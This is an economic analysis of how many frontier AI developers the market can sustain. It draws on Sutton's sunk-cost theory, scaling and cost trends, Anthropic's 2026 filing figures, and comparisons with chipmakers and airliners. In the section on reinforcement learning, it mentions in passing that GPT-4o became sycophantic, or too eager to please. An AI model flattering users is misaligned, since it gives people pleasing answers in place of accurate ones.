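Now suppose the cost of quality is proportional to u to the power b, so that a 1% improvement costs b per cent more. Each firm improves its product until the last dollar spent brings in exactly a dollar of gross profit. Free entry also makes total gross profit equal to total fixed cost. Since the two totals are equal, the two percentage increases must be equal as well:

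2(n − 1)²/n = b, or n + 1/n − 2 = b/2.

The number of firms does not depend on market size, S. In a larger market, each firm spends more on quality, by exactly enough that another firm still could not enter profitably.

| b | Cost of doubling quality | n | Whole firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 times as much | 2.6 | 2 |
| 4 | 16 times as much | 3.7 | 3 |
| 10 | 1,024 times as much | 6.9 | 6 |

With b = 4 and a market of $200 billion, three firms each spend $14.8 billion on quality and earn $22.2 billion before that cost. If a fourth entered, each would spend about $14.1 billion and earn only $12.5 billion, so the fourth stays out. In a $2 trillion market, all these dollar figures are ten times as large, so a fourth firm would still lose money.

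### What b means for AI

More firms survive when returns to research, measured in quality that customers value, diminish quickly. When b is low, a firm can win many customers from competitors by spending modestly more on research, so all firms raise their budgets until only two or three can afford to stay in the market. When b is high, extra research soon stops being worth the money, which leaves more of the market's revenue for other firms.

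The formula gives three or four whole firms when b is at least 2.7 and less than 6.4. In that range, a developer must multiply its development spending by between 6 and 84 to double what customers will pay for its model. A forecast of three or four firms therefore doesn't depend on a precise value of b. Amodei offers no estimate of b, but he says that returns to training are roughly logarithmic, so that raising the training share of a $100 billion compute budget from 50% to 70% would improve the model only a little. That suggests a high b. But customers may pay a great deal for a small improvement if it lets a model finish work that it previously left half done, and that would lower b.

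*Endogenous Sunk Cost, Quality Competition and Welfare* (Ford and Stern, 2011) restates the equations from Sutton's 1991 book, which give the same price and the same square-root formula. They also include a minimum cost of entry, which a firm must pay even if it spends nothing on quality. While the market is small, firms pay only this minimum, and their number rises with the square root of market size. Above a critical size, they begin to spend on quality and their number stops rising at that rate. In Ford and Stern's numerical example, with a cost exponent of 2, there are about 3.2 firms at the critical size, and the number then falls slowly towards 2.6. With a higher minimum cost, it would instead rise slowly towards the same limit. Market size stops affecting the number of firms entirely only if the cost of quality follows an exact power law. Otherwise, its effect shrinks as the market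 grows.

Customers can be better off even as the number of firms falls. Above the critical size in the same example, prices rise slightly but quality rises much faster, so customers get more quality per dollar.

The assumption that customers all want the same thing matters more. Three equal firms in this model charge 50% above marginal cost. A competitor whose product is two thirds as good would have to sell it at marginal cost, which leaves nothing to pay for research, and any firm further behind would sell nothing. Real customers want different things, and many are content with a weaker AI model if it is cheap.

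Sutton and Avner Shaked showed in 1983 that a market can have room for only a few firms, however large it grows, even if some customers will pay more for quality than others. Economists call this a natural oligopoly. When customers agree on which product is best, competition between the firms with the best products can push their prices so low that even the customers least willing to pay for quality prefer them to a worse product sold at cost. This requires that better products cost little more to make per unit, because otherwise a cheap, inferior product would keep its buyers.

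AI only partly meets this requirement. Better training need not raise marginal cost, but letting a model work longer on each question does, and large models cost much more to run than small ones. Ellickson gives computer chips as a clearer case. Buyers value chips almost entirely for speed or capacity, and manufacturers improve both by investing in advanced factories, without raising the marginal cost of a chip.

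### A limit that needs fewer assumptions

Sutton later proved a more general result that doesn't depend on Cournot competition or a particular cost formula. Suppose a firm can always earn a gross profit of at least a fraction d of total market spending by spending K times as much on fixed costs as any rival. Then the largest firm's market share can't fall below d/K, however big the market becomes.

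Suppose that in a $200 billion market, a firm that spends twice as much as any rival can always earn 40% of the market's revenue, or $80 billion. If the largest existing firm had only 10% of the market, its revenue would be $20 billion, and no firm could afford fixed costs above that. A newcomer could then spend $40 billion, twice as much as any rival, and earn $80 billion, so a market this fragmented can't last. Such entry stops being profitable only when the largest firm has at least 20% of the market, half of the 40% a newcomer could win.

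The theorem sets a minimum level of concentration but no maximum. A market whose largest firm must have at least a 20% share could have five equal firms, three, or one, or a large firm surrounded by dozens of small ones. Sutton's theory is therefore good evidence against a future with hundreds of equally strong developers, if heavy spending does win customers, but it can't rule out a monopoly. The exact numbers in the table above depend on the extra assumption that the firms are identical.

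### Evidence from other industries

Sutton's book compared twenty food and drink markets in six countries. For goods such as salt and sugar, where advertising does little to change what people will pay, the least concentrated markets were the larger ones. For heavily advertised goods, concentration remained substantial even in the largest markets. The theory predicts this pattern, though in any comparison across industries, some other difference between, say, sugar and breakfast cereal could explain the result.

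Supermarkets allow a cleaner test, because most people shop near home, so each city is nearly a separate market. Ellickson compared American supermarket chains, which invest heavily in large stores, distribution and a wide choice of products, with small grocery stores, which compete mainly on location. In the largest markets, the lowest combined share of the four biggest firms was above 30% for supermarkets and below 10% for small groceries. The supermarket figure was about the same in 1998 as in 1972. Ellickson also found that stores became larger when their local competitors had large stores, which is direct evidence that firms respond to one another's investment in quality.

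In *Does Sutton Apply to Supermarkets?*, Ellickson later divided almost the whole United States into 51 markets. Four to six firms took most of the sales in each, whatever its size. Larger markets had more firms, but the additional ones were fringe firms with low-quality stores. AI is fairly similar, since a few developers have models at the frontier and a dozen or so others sell weaker ones. The total number of AI developers could therefore grow while the number at the frontier stays fixed.

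*Testing for Endogenous Sunk Costs in the Retail Industry* (Román, 2010) found a similar contrast in Chile. Supermarket concentration did not vary with market size, while in kinds of retail less likely to have endogenous sunk costs, larger markets were less concentrated.

Evidence on research spending is more relevant to AI than evidence on shop floors. *Innovation and Market Structure* (Marín and Siotis, 2007) tested Sutton's theory on the chemical industry and found that the minimum level of concentration was higher in markets where firms spent more on research. The minimum was also higher where one type of product made up more of a market's sales. This makes sense because a firm that outspends its rivals on one type of product gains little if most customers want another. A general-purpose model is one product with many uses, so AI should be among the industries with a high minimum. If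 customers came to prefer separate models for law, medicine and coding, each requiring its own research, the minimum would be lower.

Large sunk costs don't concentrate an industry when customers see the products as identical and research can't make one worth more than another. *Sunk Costs and Concentration in Homogeneous Product Industries*, Marvin Lieberman's study of 31 chemical products, found more producers where sunk costs were high relative to variable costs, after allowing for market size and the cost of entry. The likely reason is that a firm with a plant it can't sell has little to gain by closing. A UCLA Anderson Review brief described this as barriers to exit without high concentration. An AI developer that has already paid for a model is in a similar position, so the number of developers could stay above the free-entry number for some time. But a model needs replacing within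 months, while a chemical plant can run for decades, so an AI developer has to decide much sooner whether to pay again.

All of this evidence concerns how industries differ, and *Market Structure* (Sutton, 2007) describes the theory's purpose in the same way. Supermarkets settled at four to six firms per market because of their costs and customers. AI has one worldwide market for its leading models and only a few years of history, so nobody can compare fifty separate AI markets to see how many firms each one settles at.

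### Two developers in a small market

A recent model of AI competition illustrates the other end of the range, where there is too little revenue to support even a second developer. *Power Couple?* (Gui and Dai, 2026) mainly studies whether the growth of AI encourages investment in renewable energy, but in one extension two developers choose how capable to make their models and then set prices. More capable models need more compute and therefore more electricity. In numerical experiments, a small market ended with a single developer, while larger markets sustained both. In one calibrated case, both developers had strong enough incentives to pursue frontier capability, even with electricity from fossil fuels, once the potential market exceeded about $170 billion.

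Gui and Dai allow for only two developers, so their experiments can't show whether an even larger market would support a third or fourth. They also put an upper limit on capability, which eventually stops the escalation in spending that Sutton describes. And they concentrate on cases in which the value of a more capable model rises at least as fast as the energy it needs. If energy is treated as the cost of quality in Sutton's model, b is 1 or less in those cases, and his formula allows at most two firms in a market of any size.

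## The case that many developers can stay close to the front

Forecasts of one developer, or of three or four, count only the companies that pay to build the most expensive models. Goldstein and Salib think this leaves out much of the competition. They agree that only a few companies build the best models. But customers can also choose models that would have been among the best six months earlier, from developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. If those models are good enough for most work, even a lone leader can't charge much more than these fast followers.

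### Costs relative to the market

Goldstein and Salib argue that a fixed cost keeps competitors out only if it is large compared with the revenue they could earn. They cite speculation that GPT-5 cost $1 billion to train. They put the cost of inference for ChatGPT's 900 million users at about $5 billion, and OpenAI's 2025 revenue at more than $13 billion. On these figures, the revenue left after inference would pay for the training run eight times over.

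The principle is right, but the relevant fixed cost is a developer's whole research budget, not one training run. OpenAI's plan to triple its compute spending to about $50 billion in 2026 implies that it spent about $17 billion in 2025. Half of that went to research and training, which would use up all the revenue left after inference costs. Goldstein and Salib, like Amodei, attribute the leading companies' losses mostly to investment, but a developer that wants to keep its lead must keep investing.

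They also compare AI to a factory that makes ping-pong balls. Once the factory reaches capacity, a second firm may be able to build the next factory as cheaply as the first firm could, so a high fixed cost alone doesn't create a natural monopoly. This comparison fits data centres better than models. A developer that runs out of chips can rent more and run the same model on them, while a second developer has to train its own model.

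Developers behind the leader give up less quality than the difference in budgets suggests. Under the scaling laws that developers use to plan training, a model's error in predicting text falls as a power of the training compute, C. If the error is proportional to C^−0.1, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute has an error only 26% higher, and halving the error takes 1,024 times as much compute. Goldstein and Salib likewise say that doubling performance takes several orders of magnitude more compute.

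Slow returns to compute also leave room for more leaders. In the version of Sutton's model in the previous section, six firms can survive if doubling quality multiplies costs by 1,024, and ten can if it multiplies them by 100,000. But that model measures quality by what customers will pay, and a small fall in prediction error can raise that a great deal.

### A railway that gets cheaper to build

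Better training methods make it even cheaper to follow the leading developers. Goldstein and Salib cite an Epoch AI estimate that training costs halve every eight months, and they imagine a nineteenth-century railway industry in which the cost of laying track fell at the same rate.

Suppose the first company spends $1 billion on a line. After three years, the cost would have halved four and a half times, so a competitor could build an equally good line for $1 billion ÷ 2^4.5, or about $44 million. The second line would still duplicate the first, but the waste would be less than a twentieth of what it would have been at the start, so even slightly better service could justify building it. Goldstein and Salib also cite real cases from Narechania in which new technology ended an apparent natural monopoly, such as lorries competing with railways and mobile phones with landlines.

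The first company does much worse on the same numbers. Suppose it earns $100 million a year above its running costs, so it has recovered $300 million when the competitor arrives. If competition halves the markup and the two companies split the traffic, each earns $25 million a year. The newcomer recovers its costs in less than two years, while the first company needs another 28. A company that foresaw this would not build the line unless it could earn far more before anyone copied it. *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (Wheeler, 2026) warns that a bust like those of the railways could let dominant AI firms absorb their rivals, so a period with many developers might end with only a few.

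AI also differs from a railway because the best product keeps changing. A new line along the same route is as useful as the old one, but a copy of a three-year-old model has to compete with much better models. In *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months* (2024), Cottier and Rahman found that the cost of the largest models was doubling every eight months, while the cost of matching an existing model was halving at the same rate. In *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (2024), Cottier, Rahman and colleagues gave a similar growth rate of two to three times a year. If both eight-month rates held for three years, costs would change as follows.

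| Time since a $1 billion model | Cost of matching it | Cost of the newest leading model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $354 million | $2.8 billion |
| 2 years | $125 million | $8 billion |
| 3 years | $44 million | $22.6 billion |

The cost of staying a fixed distance behind follows from the same rates. A model from L months ago cost less to build in the first place, by a factor of 2^(L/8), and efficiency gains since then have reduced the cost of matching it by the same factor again. If the newest model costs F, the follower pays

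F × 2^(−L/4).

Staying eight months behind therefore costs a quarter as much as leading, and staying a year behind costs an eighth. But the follower's costs still double every eight months, as the leader's do, so many developers can stay close to the front only if revenue from slightly older models also grows quickly.

Followers can also save on research. DeepSeek's cost figure for V3 left out the research behind it, but Goldstein and Salib reply that the research is now done, so anyone can build a similar model for about $5 million. This is a good answer for V3, but a developer trying to match next year's best model will need methods that the leaders may not have published.

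### Practice problems and personal taste

Goldstein and Salib think that reinforcement learning lets a newcomer improve its model without millions of users, because progress now depends mainly on the practice environments that a developer's engineers build. Too much training on users' preferences can even make a model worse, and they give the example of GPT-4o, which became sycophantic, or too eager to please.

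They accept that data from people could matter again for work that is hard to simulate. A model learning to be an electrician might have to watch someone over video and direct their hands. But the developer might well pay that person, who would then be more a teacher than a user. A company with enough money could buy such lessons before it had any customers, though they would add to its fixed costs.

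Customers may also want more than one model. Goldstein and Salib, like Amodei, think the leading models differ in style and strengths, and they expect some people to pay for two or more indefinitely. These differences help more developers cover their costs. But they also weaken the argument from fast followers, because the more customers care which model they use, the less a cheap alternative limits what a leader can charge.

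### A contestable market can have one firm

Economists call a market contestable if companies can enter and leave so easily that the threat of entry keeps prices down. A contestable market can have many firms or only one. In the first section's example, a single developer could serve 100 million subscribers at a cost of $150 each. If a newcomer could set up overnight and leave without losing money, the developer could charge little more than $150, but it would still be the only one in the market. Vipra and Korinek warned that barriers to entry or predatory pricing could make the market for AI models less contestable.

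There is good evidence that newcomers can challenge the leaders. Goldstein and Salib point out that in 2017 Google had just invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and had plenty of money and computing power, yet OpenAI and Anthropic overtook it. But both needed enormous investments, and newcomers' ability to replace a leader doesn't necessarily mean the market has room for twenty leaders at once.

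In *Old Moats for New Models*, Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj distinguish between controlling the knowledge an innovation creates and controlling the specialised infrastructure and skills a competitor would need. In AI, knowledge of how to train a good model spreads fairly easily, but the chips for a frontier model remain scarce and expensive. Imitation can therefore be easy even if very few companies can afford to lead.

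Easy imitation may even reduce the number of leaders. In the previous section's Cournot example, customers spend $200 billion, each developer has a fixed cost of $10 billion, and four developers survive. If fast followers take half of that spending, the remaining $100 billion supports three leaders. If they take 70%, the remaining $60 billion supports two. The leaders could respond by spending less on development. In Sutton's model, they would cut their budgets in proportion to their revenue, so their number would stay the same but the frontier would advance more slowly.

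Goldstein and Salib's scenario for 2045 has this problem. World output has reached $672 trillion, and four leading AI companies each have revenue of $10 trillion. Competition from one another and from fast followers has pushed their prices down almost to the cost of running the models, which leaves each company a 1% margin, or $100 billion. If that margin has to pay for development, each company can spend only twice what OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026, in a world economy six times as large, and it makes no profit. If the $100 billion is what remains after development, prices must be higher than the scenario assumes. Goldstein and Salib present the scenario as only one possibility among many, but even this one has only four leaders.

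### Why four leaders might be a good number

Goldstein and Salib think that about four leaders, with fast followers close behind, may be nearly ideal for innovation, so their view of competition doesn't require many developers at the frontier. They rely on Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt's theory of growth through creative destruction, which earned the two economists a share of the 2025 Nobel Prize in economics. In this theory, a company pays for research because success brings monopoly profits until someone else's innovation replaces its own. It invests less if it expects a rival to replace it soon.

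Competition can also encourage research. A company that is level with its rivals earns little and has much to gain from pulling ahead, while a secure monopolist gains less from improving its own product. Innovation may therefore be greatest at a moderate level of competition, which Goldstein and Salib call a "sweet spot". They cite Aghion and Howitt's original model for this, but in that model more market power leads to more research. The sweet spot comes from a 2005 paper in which Aghion, Howitt and three colleagues argued that tougher competition encourages firms that are level to innovate but discourages firms that are behind, since catching up becomes less profitable.

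In a hypothetical example, a new model costs $10 billion to develop and earns $2 billion a month until followers match it. With an eight-month lead, the developer would make a profit of $6 billion. With a three-month lead, it would lose $4 billion, so it wouldn't develop the model. With a three-year lead, it would collect $72 billion from one model and have little reason to hurry with the next. Like a patent that eventually expires, a moderate lead rewards the developer for innovating and then forces it to innovate again.

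This reasoning makes it plausible that some level of competition is best, but it doesn't show that the best level is four firms. Goldstein and Salib don't estimate the level, and they assume for the sake of argument that the leaders earn unusually high profits, which they acknowledge is not yet the case. Their better argument for having several leaders rather than one is that even the best researchers disagree about how to improve AI, so several companies making different bets may find something that a single developer would miss. Some of the spending that looks like duplication is therefore a search for better methods. Goldstein and Salib advise leaving the market alone for now, but they judge it by innovation and treat the case for slowing AI down for safety as a separate question.

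### When a leader chooses how much followers can learn

Goldstein and Salib expect fast following to continue indefinitely, but leaders have some control over how easy it is. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyses a developer that chooses how open to make its model, for example by releasing the weights, documentation and adaptation tools.

Their analysis has two periods. At first there is only one developer, which sets a high or low fee and a level of openness, η. A customer company adapts the developer's model for its own application. A rival developer then arrives and charges the low fee. Openness makes the first developer's model easier to adapt, so the customer uses it more, but the public knowledge also makes the rival's model easier to adapt. On the other hand, the customer has gained experience with the first model. Let Q be its use in the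 first period and k the strength of the resulting cost saving. If both developers charge the low fee in the second period, the customer stays with the first when

kQ ≥ η.

If k is small, keeping the customer is too expensive. The developer opens its model fully, charges the high fee and accepts that the customer will leave, a strategy that Xu and colleagues call Harvest. At a moderate k, it keeps the high fee but restricts openness so that the rival benefits less (Defend). At a high k, it charges the low fee to encourage use and can be more open (Dominate). In one of their numerical illustrations, openness drops from 1.5 to about 0.3 when k passes 0.19, rises gradually to 0.4, and jumps to 1.1 when k reaches about 0.24.

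A leader may therefore make it harder for others to follow just when it has most to gain from doing so. In an extension where the rival must pay to enter, the first developer can sometimes limit openness just enough to make entry unprofitable and then charge a monopoly fee. This works only at intermediate entry costs, because restricting openness can't make cheap entry unprofitable, and the rival stays out anyway if entry is very expensive.

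A rule requiring full openness can backfire. A developer that would have chosen Dominate can no longer keep its customer, so it charges the high fee while it can. If the harm from that fee exceeds the benefit of easier adaptation later, society is worse off, an outcome Xu and colleagues call an "openness trap". At intermediate entry costs, however, the same rule can benefit society by letting the rival enter.

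In this analysis, customers gain experience, but the AI model itself doesn't improve. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't remove the advantage, and a developer that no longer needs user data may still benefit from having had users first. But Xu and colleagues hold the quality of the underlying models fixed and allow only one entrant, so their results can't show how many developers could afford to build frontier models. Little empirical work exists on the costs and benefits of openness either, according to *Economic Incentives of Open Source Foundation Models*.

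### Four possible markets

*Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) describes four futures that depend on how interchangeable models become and how much capital it takes to build a competitive one.

| | Less capital needed | More capital needed |
|---|---|---|
| Models are interchangeable | Generic AI: more companies catch up, and models resemble medicines whose patents have expired | Brent Crude AI: a few very large companies sell much the same thing |
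| Models differ | Specialized Frontiers: different fields have different leaders | Big AI: each generation costs more, and only the largest companies can keep up |

Goldstein and Salib's view belongs on the left. Their argument about fast followers points towards Generic AI, and their argument about product differences points towards Specialized Frontiers. Amodei's forecast of three or four distinct and profitable developers is closest to Big AI, which Gahntz thinks is the only scenario that would justify the leading developers' valuations.

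In the natural-monopoly view, as in Brent Crude AI, capital costs are high and models are close substitutes, but fewer developers survive. Crude oil supports several large companies partly because each oilfield has limited output. A developer can run copies of its model on as many chips as it can get, so if all models were equally good, a price war could leave only one developer.

The capital needed to build a competitive model also depends on how up to date customers need it to be. At the eight-month rates above, matching last year's standard takes an eighth of the leader's training budget, so a developer needs the full amount only if its customers will pay for nothing less than the best model available.

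## Whether development costs grow as fast as revenue

How many developers the market will have room for depends largely on whether revenue or research budgets grow faster. For years outsiders had to piece both numbers together from leaks and estimates. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus the company filed in October before selling shares to the public, led to much better figures for one of the leading developers.

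### Anthropic's accounts

In the first half of 2025, Anthropic spent $2.3 billion on compute and infrastructure and had $1.2 billion in revenue. In the first half of 2026, it spent $8.9 billion and had $16.3 billion in revenue, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Revenue grew about fourteenfold, while spending on compute and infrastructure grew less than fourfold. Compute cost $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 (Forlini, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, 2026), which was less than half of that quarter's revenue.

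In the third quarter, however, revenue rose 47% while compute spending rose about 75%, to the nearly $10 billion given in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

| Period | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Compute per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | $1.2 billion | $2.3 billion | $2.01 |
| First quarter of 2026 | $4.7 billion | $3.3 billion | $0.71 |
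| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $0.48 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | nearly $10 billion | just under $0.59 |

Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and lost $567 million in the third. The company attributed the loss to $5.0 billion of compute bought on short-term contracts, which cost "significantly more" than its multi-year ones, and to $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Anthropic bought about half of the quarter's compute at these higher prices, so its costs rose partly because it paid more for chips. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that price cuts and discounts for customers also reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters.

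How much of the compute goes to research is less clear. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) puts the cost of serving customers in the first half of 2026 at $2.4 billion and the cost of research compute at $9.7 billion. The research figure can't be right as described, because it exceeds the whole compute bill of $8.9 billion. It may include researchers' pay. If the $2.4 billion is right and is all compute, at most $6.5 billion was left for research and other uses, such as free accounts. For 2025, Epoch AI used press reports to estimate $4.1 billion for research and $2.7 billion for inference, which makes research 60% of the total.

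Anthropic has also promised to buy far more compute than it uses today. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) put these commitments at roughly $800 billion in October. An amendment on 10 November raised the total to $900.9 billion, according to *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026). The payments run for almost twenty years, with $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September 2026. That is slightly more than the roughly $68 billion Anthropic would earn in a year at its third-quarter rate.

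### OpenAI, SpaceX and two smaller developers

The figures for OpenAI are rougher. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that its revenue run rate, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year, rose from $13 billion in August 2025 to more than $40 billion a year later. Its planned compute spending also tripled, to $50 billion, or about $1.25 for each dollar of revenue, roughly the same ratio as in 2025. Sutton's theory predicts something like this, since firms that compete on quality put extra revenue into research.

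SpaceX reported its first profit as a public company in October, which Parekh attributes to its AI business. But that business includes renting chips to Anthropic, so SpaceX may still be losing money on its own models.

Epoch AI also has figures for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. MiniMax spent $142 million on research compute in the first nine months of 2025, on revenue of $53 million. Z.ai spent $183 million in half a year, on revenue of $27 million. MiniMax therefore spent about $2.70 on research compute per dollar of revenue and Z.ai about $6.80, compared with about $0.90 at Anthropic in 2025. Following the frontier costs far less than leading it, but sales covered a smaller share of research compute at these two companies than at Anthropic.

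### A single run is a small part of the bill

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared final training runs with whole research budgets at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai. They took the two Chinese companies' budgets from their listing documents and OpenAI's from an earlier Epoch estimate. They then calculated what each published model's final run cost:

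cost = operations ÷ (a chip's maximum operations per hour × share of the maximum achieved) × price of a chip-hour.

For example, a run of 10^25 arithmetic operations on Nvidia's H800 chips, working at a quarter of their maximum speed, takes about 11 million chip-hours and costs $22 million at $2 an hour. Denain and Wu allowed for speeds of roughly 15% to 35% of the maximum and prices of $1.50 to $3 an hour. The same run could then cost anywhere from $12 million to $56 million, so these estimates are very uncertain.

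| Developer | Research compute budget | Share spent on final runs | Budget per dollar of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% | $10.40 |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% | $8.10 |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | $4.40 |

The rest paid for experiments, generating training data and unreleased models. MiniMax's share drops to about 12% excluding its Hailuo video models, though some of the research budget was presumably for Hailuo too.

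If followers save on experiments, final runs should take a larger share of their research budgets. MiniMax fits that expectation and Z.ai doesn't. This is very weak evidence about how much followers save, because it comes from only three companies and Hailuo makes one of them an awkward case.

If final training runs make up a tenth of the fixed cost, counting only those runs makes the square-root rule overstate the number of developers by a factor of about 3.2.

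The growth rate also depends on which cost is measured. In 2024, Cottier and colleagues published a growth rate of two to three times a year for the cost of individual training runs. Total compute spending has since grown faster. According to You, Anthropic's grows about fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in all of 2023, about as much as it spends in four days at its latest rate.

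### A rough count

The square-root rule uses only the market's annual revenue and each developer's annual fixed cost. In August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined revenue run rate of about $105 billion. If research still takes half of OpenAI's $50 billion in compute spending, its fixed cost is $25 billion. Anthropic's fixed cost is about $24 billion if research still takes 60% of its compute, as in 2025, and it spends nearly $40 billion a year on compute. With a fixed cost of around $25 billion each, the rule gives the square root of 105/25, or just over two developers.

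This result assumes that developers are identical, that total spending is fixed, that competition is Cournot, and that each developer must pay for its research with revenue from this market. The result depends heavily on these assumptions.

| Case | Revenue | Fixed cost | Result | Developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | $105 billion | $25 billion | 2.0 | 2 |
| August 2025 | $18.5 billion | $8 billion | 1.5 | 1 |
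| Staff and other research costs add $10 billion | $105 billion | $35 billion | 1.7 | 1 |
| Only final runs count as fixed cost | $105 billion | $2.5 billion | 6.5 | 6 |
| Revenue triples before the research pays off | $315 billion | $25 billion | 3.5 | 3 |
| Margins stay at 75% however many compete | $105 billion | $25 billion | 3.2 | 3 |

The row for August 2025 combines OpenAI's run rate with Anthropic's third-quarter revenue and uses half of OpenAI's 2025 compute spending as the fixed cost. Korinek and Vipra had thought it unclear whether revenue or fixed costs would grow faster. At least over the following twelve months, revenue did, growing nearly sixfold while the fixed cost grew about threefold, so the market could support more developers.

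The estimate of two developers is probably too low. It leaves out what Google, Meta and everyone else earn from AI, although total revenue would have to reach $225 billion before there was room for a third developer. Timing matters more, because developers do research in one year to earn money in the next, and revenue is growing quickly. Combined revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025 and grew another 3.5 times in the first eight months of 2026.

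But some of that growth may already have slowed. Anthropic's annualized revenue had reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July, and its revenue for the third quarter was equivalent to $68 billion a year. If the two figures are comparable, most of the quarter's growth happened before August.

There are still at least three frontier developers because they don't yet have to cover their costs from AI sales. Google and Meta can fund research from advertising, and OpenAI and Anthropic have investors. The rule applies to a market in which that money has run out or the investors want it back.

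### A forecast for 2028

In *The Intelligence Consolidation*, written when GPT-4.5 was new, the blogger tmychow made one of the more specific forecasts that rising costs will reduce the number of frontier developers. GPT-4 had cost about $63 million to train, and on the trend at the time, a model in 2028 would use about 300 times as much physical computing and cost about $19 billion.

tmychow then used the cost of a run to estimate the cost of the data centre behind it. GPT-4's run took three months, so a data centre that lasts four years has time for sixteen such runs. At $19 billion per run, the data centre would cost $304 billion. Using a lower ratio of building costs to chip costs, taken from one of xAI's data centres, halves the estimate to $152 billion. The lower figure would have used up all of Microsoft's cash and a year of its free cash flow, so tmychow expected that even the largest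 technology companies could back only a few developers.

The $19 billion forecast for one final training run still looks reasonable. If a tenth of OpenAI's research compute goes to final runs, those runs cost about $2.5 billion in 2026. Tripling each year would bring that to $22.5 billion in 2028, though this total would cover all of the year's final runs.

The data centre figures now look less daunting. The forecast $304 billion is less than a third of annual spending on AI chips and data centres, which was approaching $1 trillion in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Anthropic alone expects to incur $451.6 billion of its commitments before the end of 2030. The forecast also counts the full cost of a data centre as a training cost, although the data centre can serve customers between training runs.

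Its conclusion could still be right for another reason. If final runs cost $19 billion and remain a tenth of research compute, all research compute would cost $190 billion a year. Three developers would then need a market of $1.7 trillion, about 1.5% of world output. For the market to reach that size by August 2028, the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic would have to keep quadrupling every year. If revenue only tripled each year, the market could support two developers, and if it doubled, one. These estimates may understate the number of developers, because developers would be unlikely to keep multiplying their research budgets if revenue fell that far behind.

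### Chip factories and airliners

In the early 2000s, 26 manufacturers could make chips at 130 nanometres, then an advanced scale. By 2020 only three could make chips at 7 nanometres, and tmychow now counts only Taiwan's TSMC at the frontier. Samsung and Intel are still trying to keep up. A leading factory cost around $4 million in the late 1960s and costs $20 billion or more today. The price doubles every four years, according to an old industry rule of thumb.

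At that pace, the cost of a factory rises 32-fold in twenty years. Worldwide chip sales only about doubled between 2000 and 2020, so they fell sixteenfold relative to the cost of a factory. The square-root rule would predict a fourfold drop in the number of manufacturers, from 26 to six or seven. The actual drop was larger, even though factory costs had begun to rise more slowly in the 1990s, according to tmychow. A likely explanation is that buyers of the fastest chips won't accept slower ones, so a firm that falls a generation behind loses the customers who would have paid for its next factory.

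That could happen to AI developers too, but the big difference is revenue growth. Chip sales took two decades to double, while AI revenue has been more than doubling every year. A chipmaker must also build its own factory and learn to run it, while an AI developer can rent a data centre that someone else runs. Most of the manufacturers that dropped out did not close. GlobalFoundries gave up on 7-nanometre chips in 2018 but kept selling older kinds, which stay useful for many years. But an AI developer that drops out has much less time to sell its existing models.

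Large passenger aircraft have a similar history. Developing a new design costs many billions of dollars before the first sale. Lockheed stopped making airliners in the 1980s after heavy losses on its TriStar, and Boeing bought McDonnell Douglas in 1997, leaving Boeing and Airbus with nearly all the market. But a successful airliner sells for decades, so a company that misjudges one design may not survive to try another, whereas an AI developer can recover from a bad model within months. Each aircraft also costs tens of millions of dollars to build, so duplicated development is a smaller share of total costs than it is in AI.

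European governments financed Airbus when it could not have supported itself, and China is now doing the same for its own aircraft manufacturer, COMAC. A state that wants a national AI developer could likewise fund one that the market would not support.

### Chips or money

A shortage of chips, as well as high costs, could limit the number of developers. Epoch AI estimated that the five largest developers used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100 equivalents out of roughly 16 million in operation. Those chips could have supplied nine developers of OpenAI's size if nobody else had needed any.

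That ceiling is falling, because OpenAI's computing power was growing about fourfold a year and the world's about threefold. If both continued, OpenAI's share would double in about two and a half years, to somewhat more than a fifth, and the same calculation would put the ceiling at four developers. In Epoch's illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic together go from 20% of the world's compute to about 80% within five years. After that, they could grow only as fast as the supply of chips. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* estimates that the computing power of chips sold has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

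Observers disagree about whether chips or money will run short first. Hoffman (2026), in *The AI boom's next bottleneck is money, not chips*, describes growing fear among the boom's lenders. Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, studied Anthropic's expansion and thinks finance is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

Anthropic's situation supports Hutcheson. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, yet it was paying a premium for compute at short notice. The technology analyst Nick Patience cites a November survey in which 62% of companies using Claude had work slowed or blocked by usage limits in the previous month, compared with 37% for ChatGPT and 32% for Gemini. Some of those limits came from customers' own subscription plans, but Anthropic had money to spare and unmet demand, so it was mainly short of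 chips.

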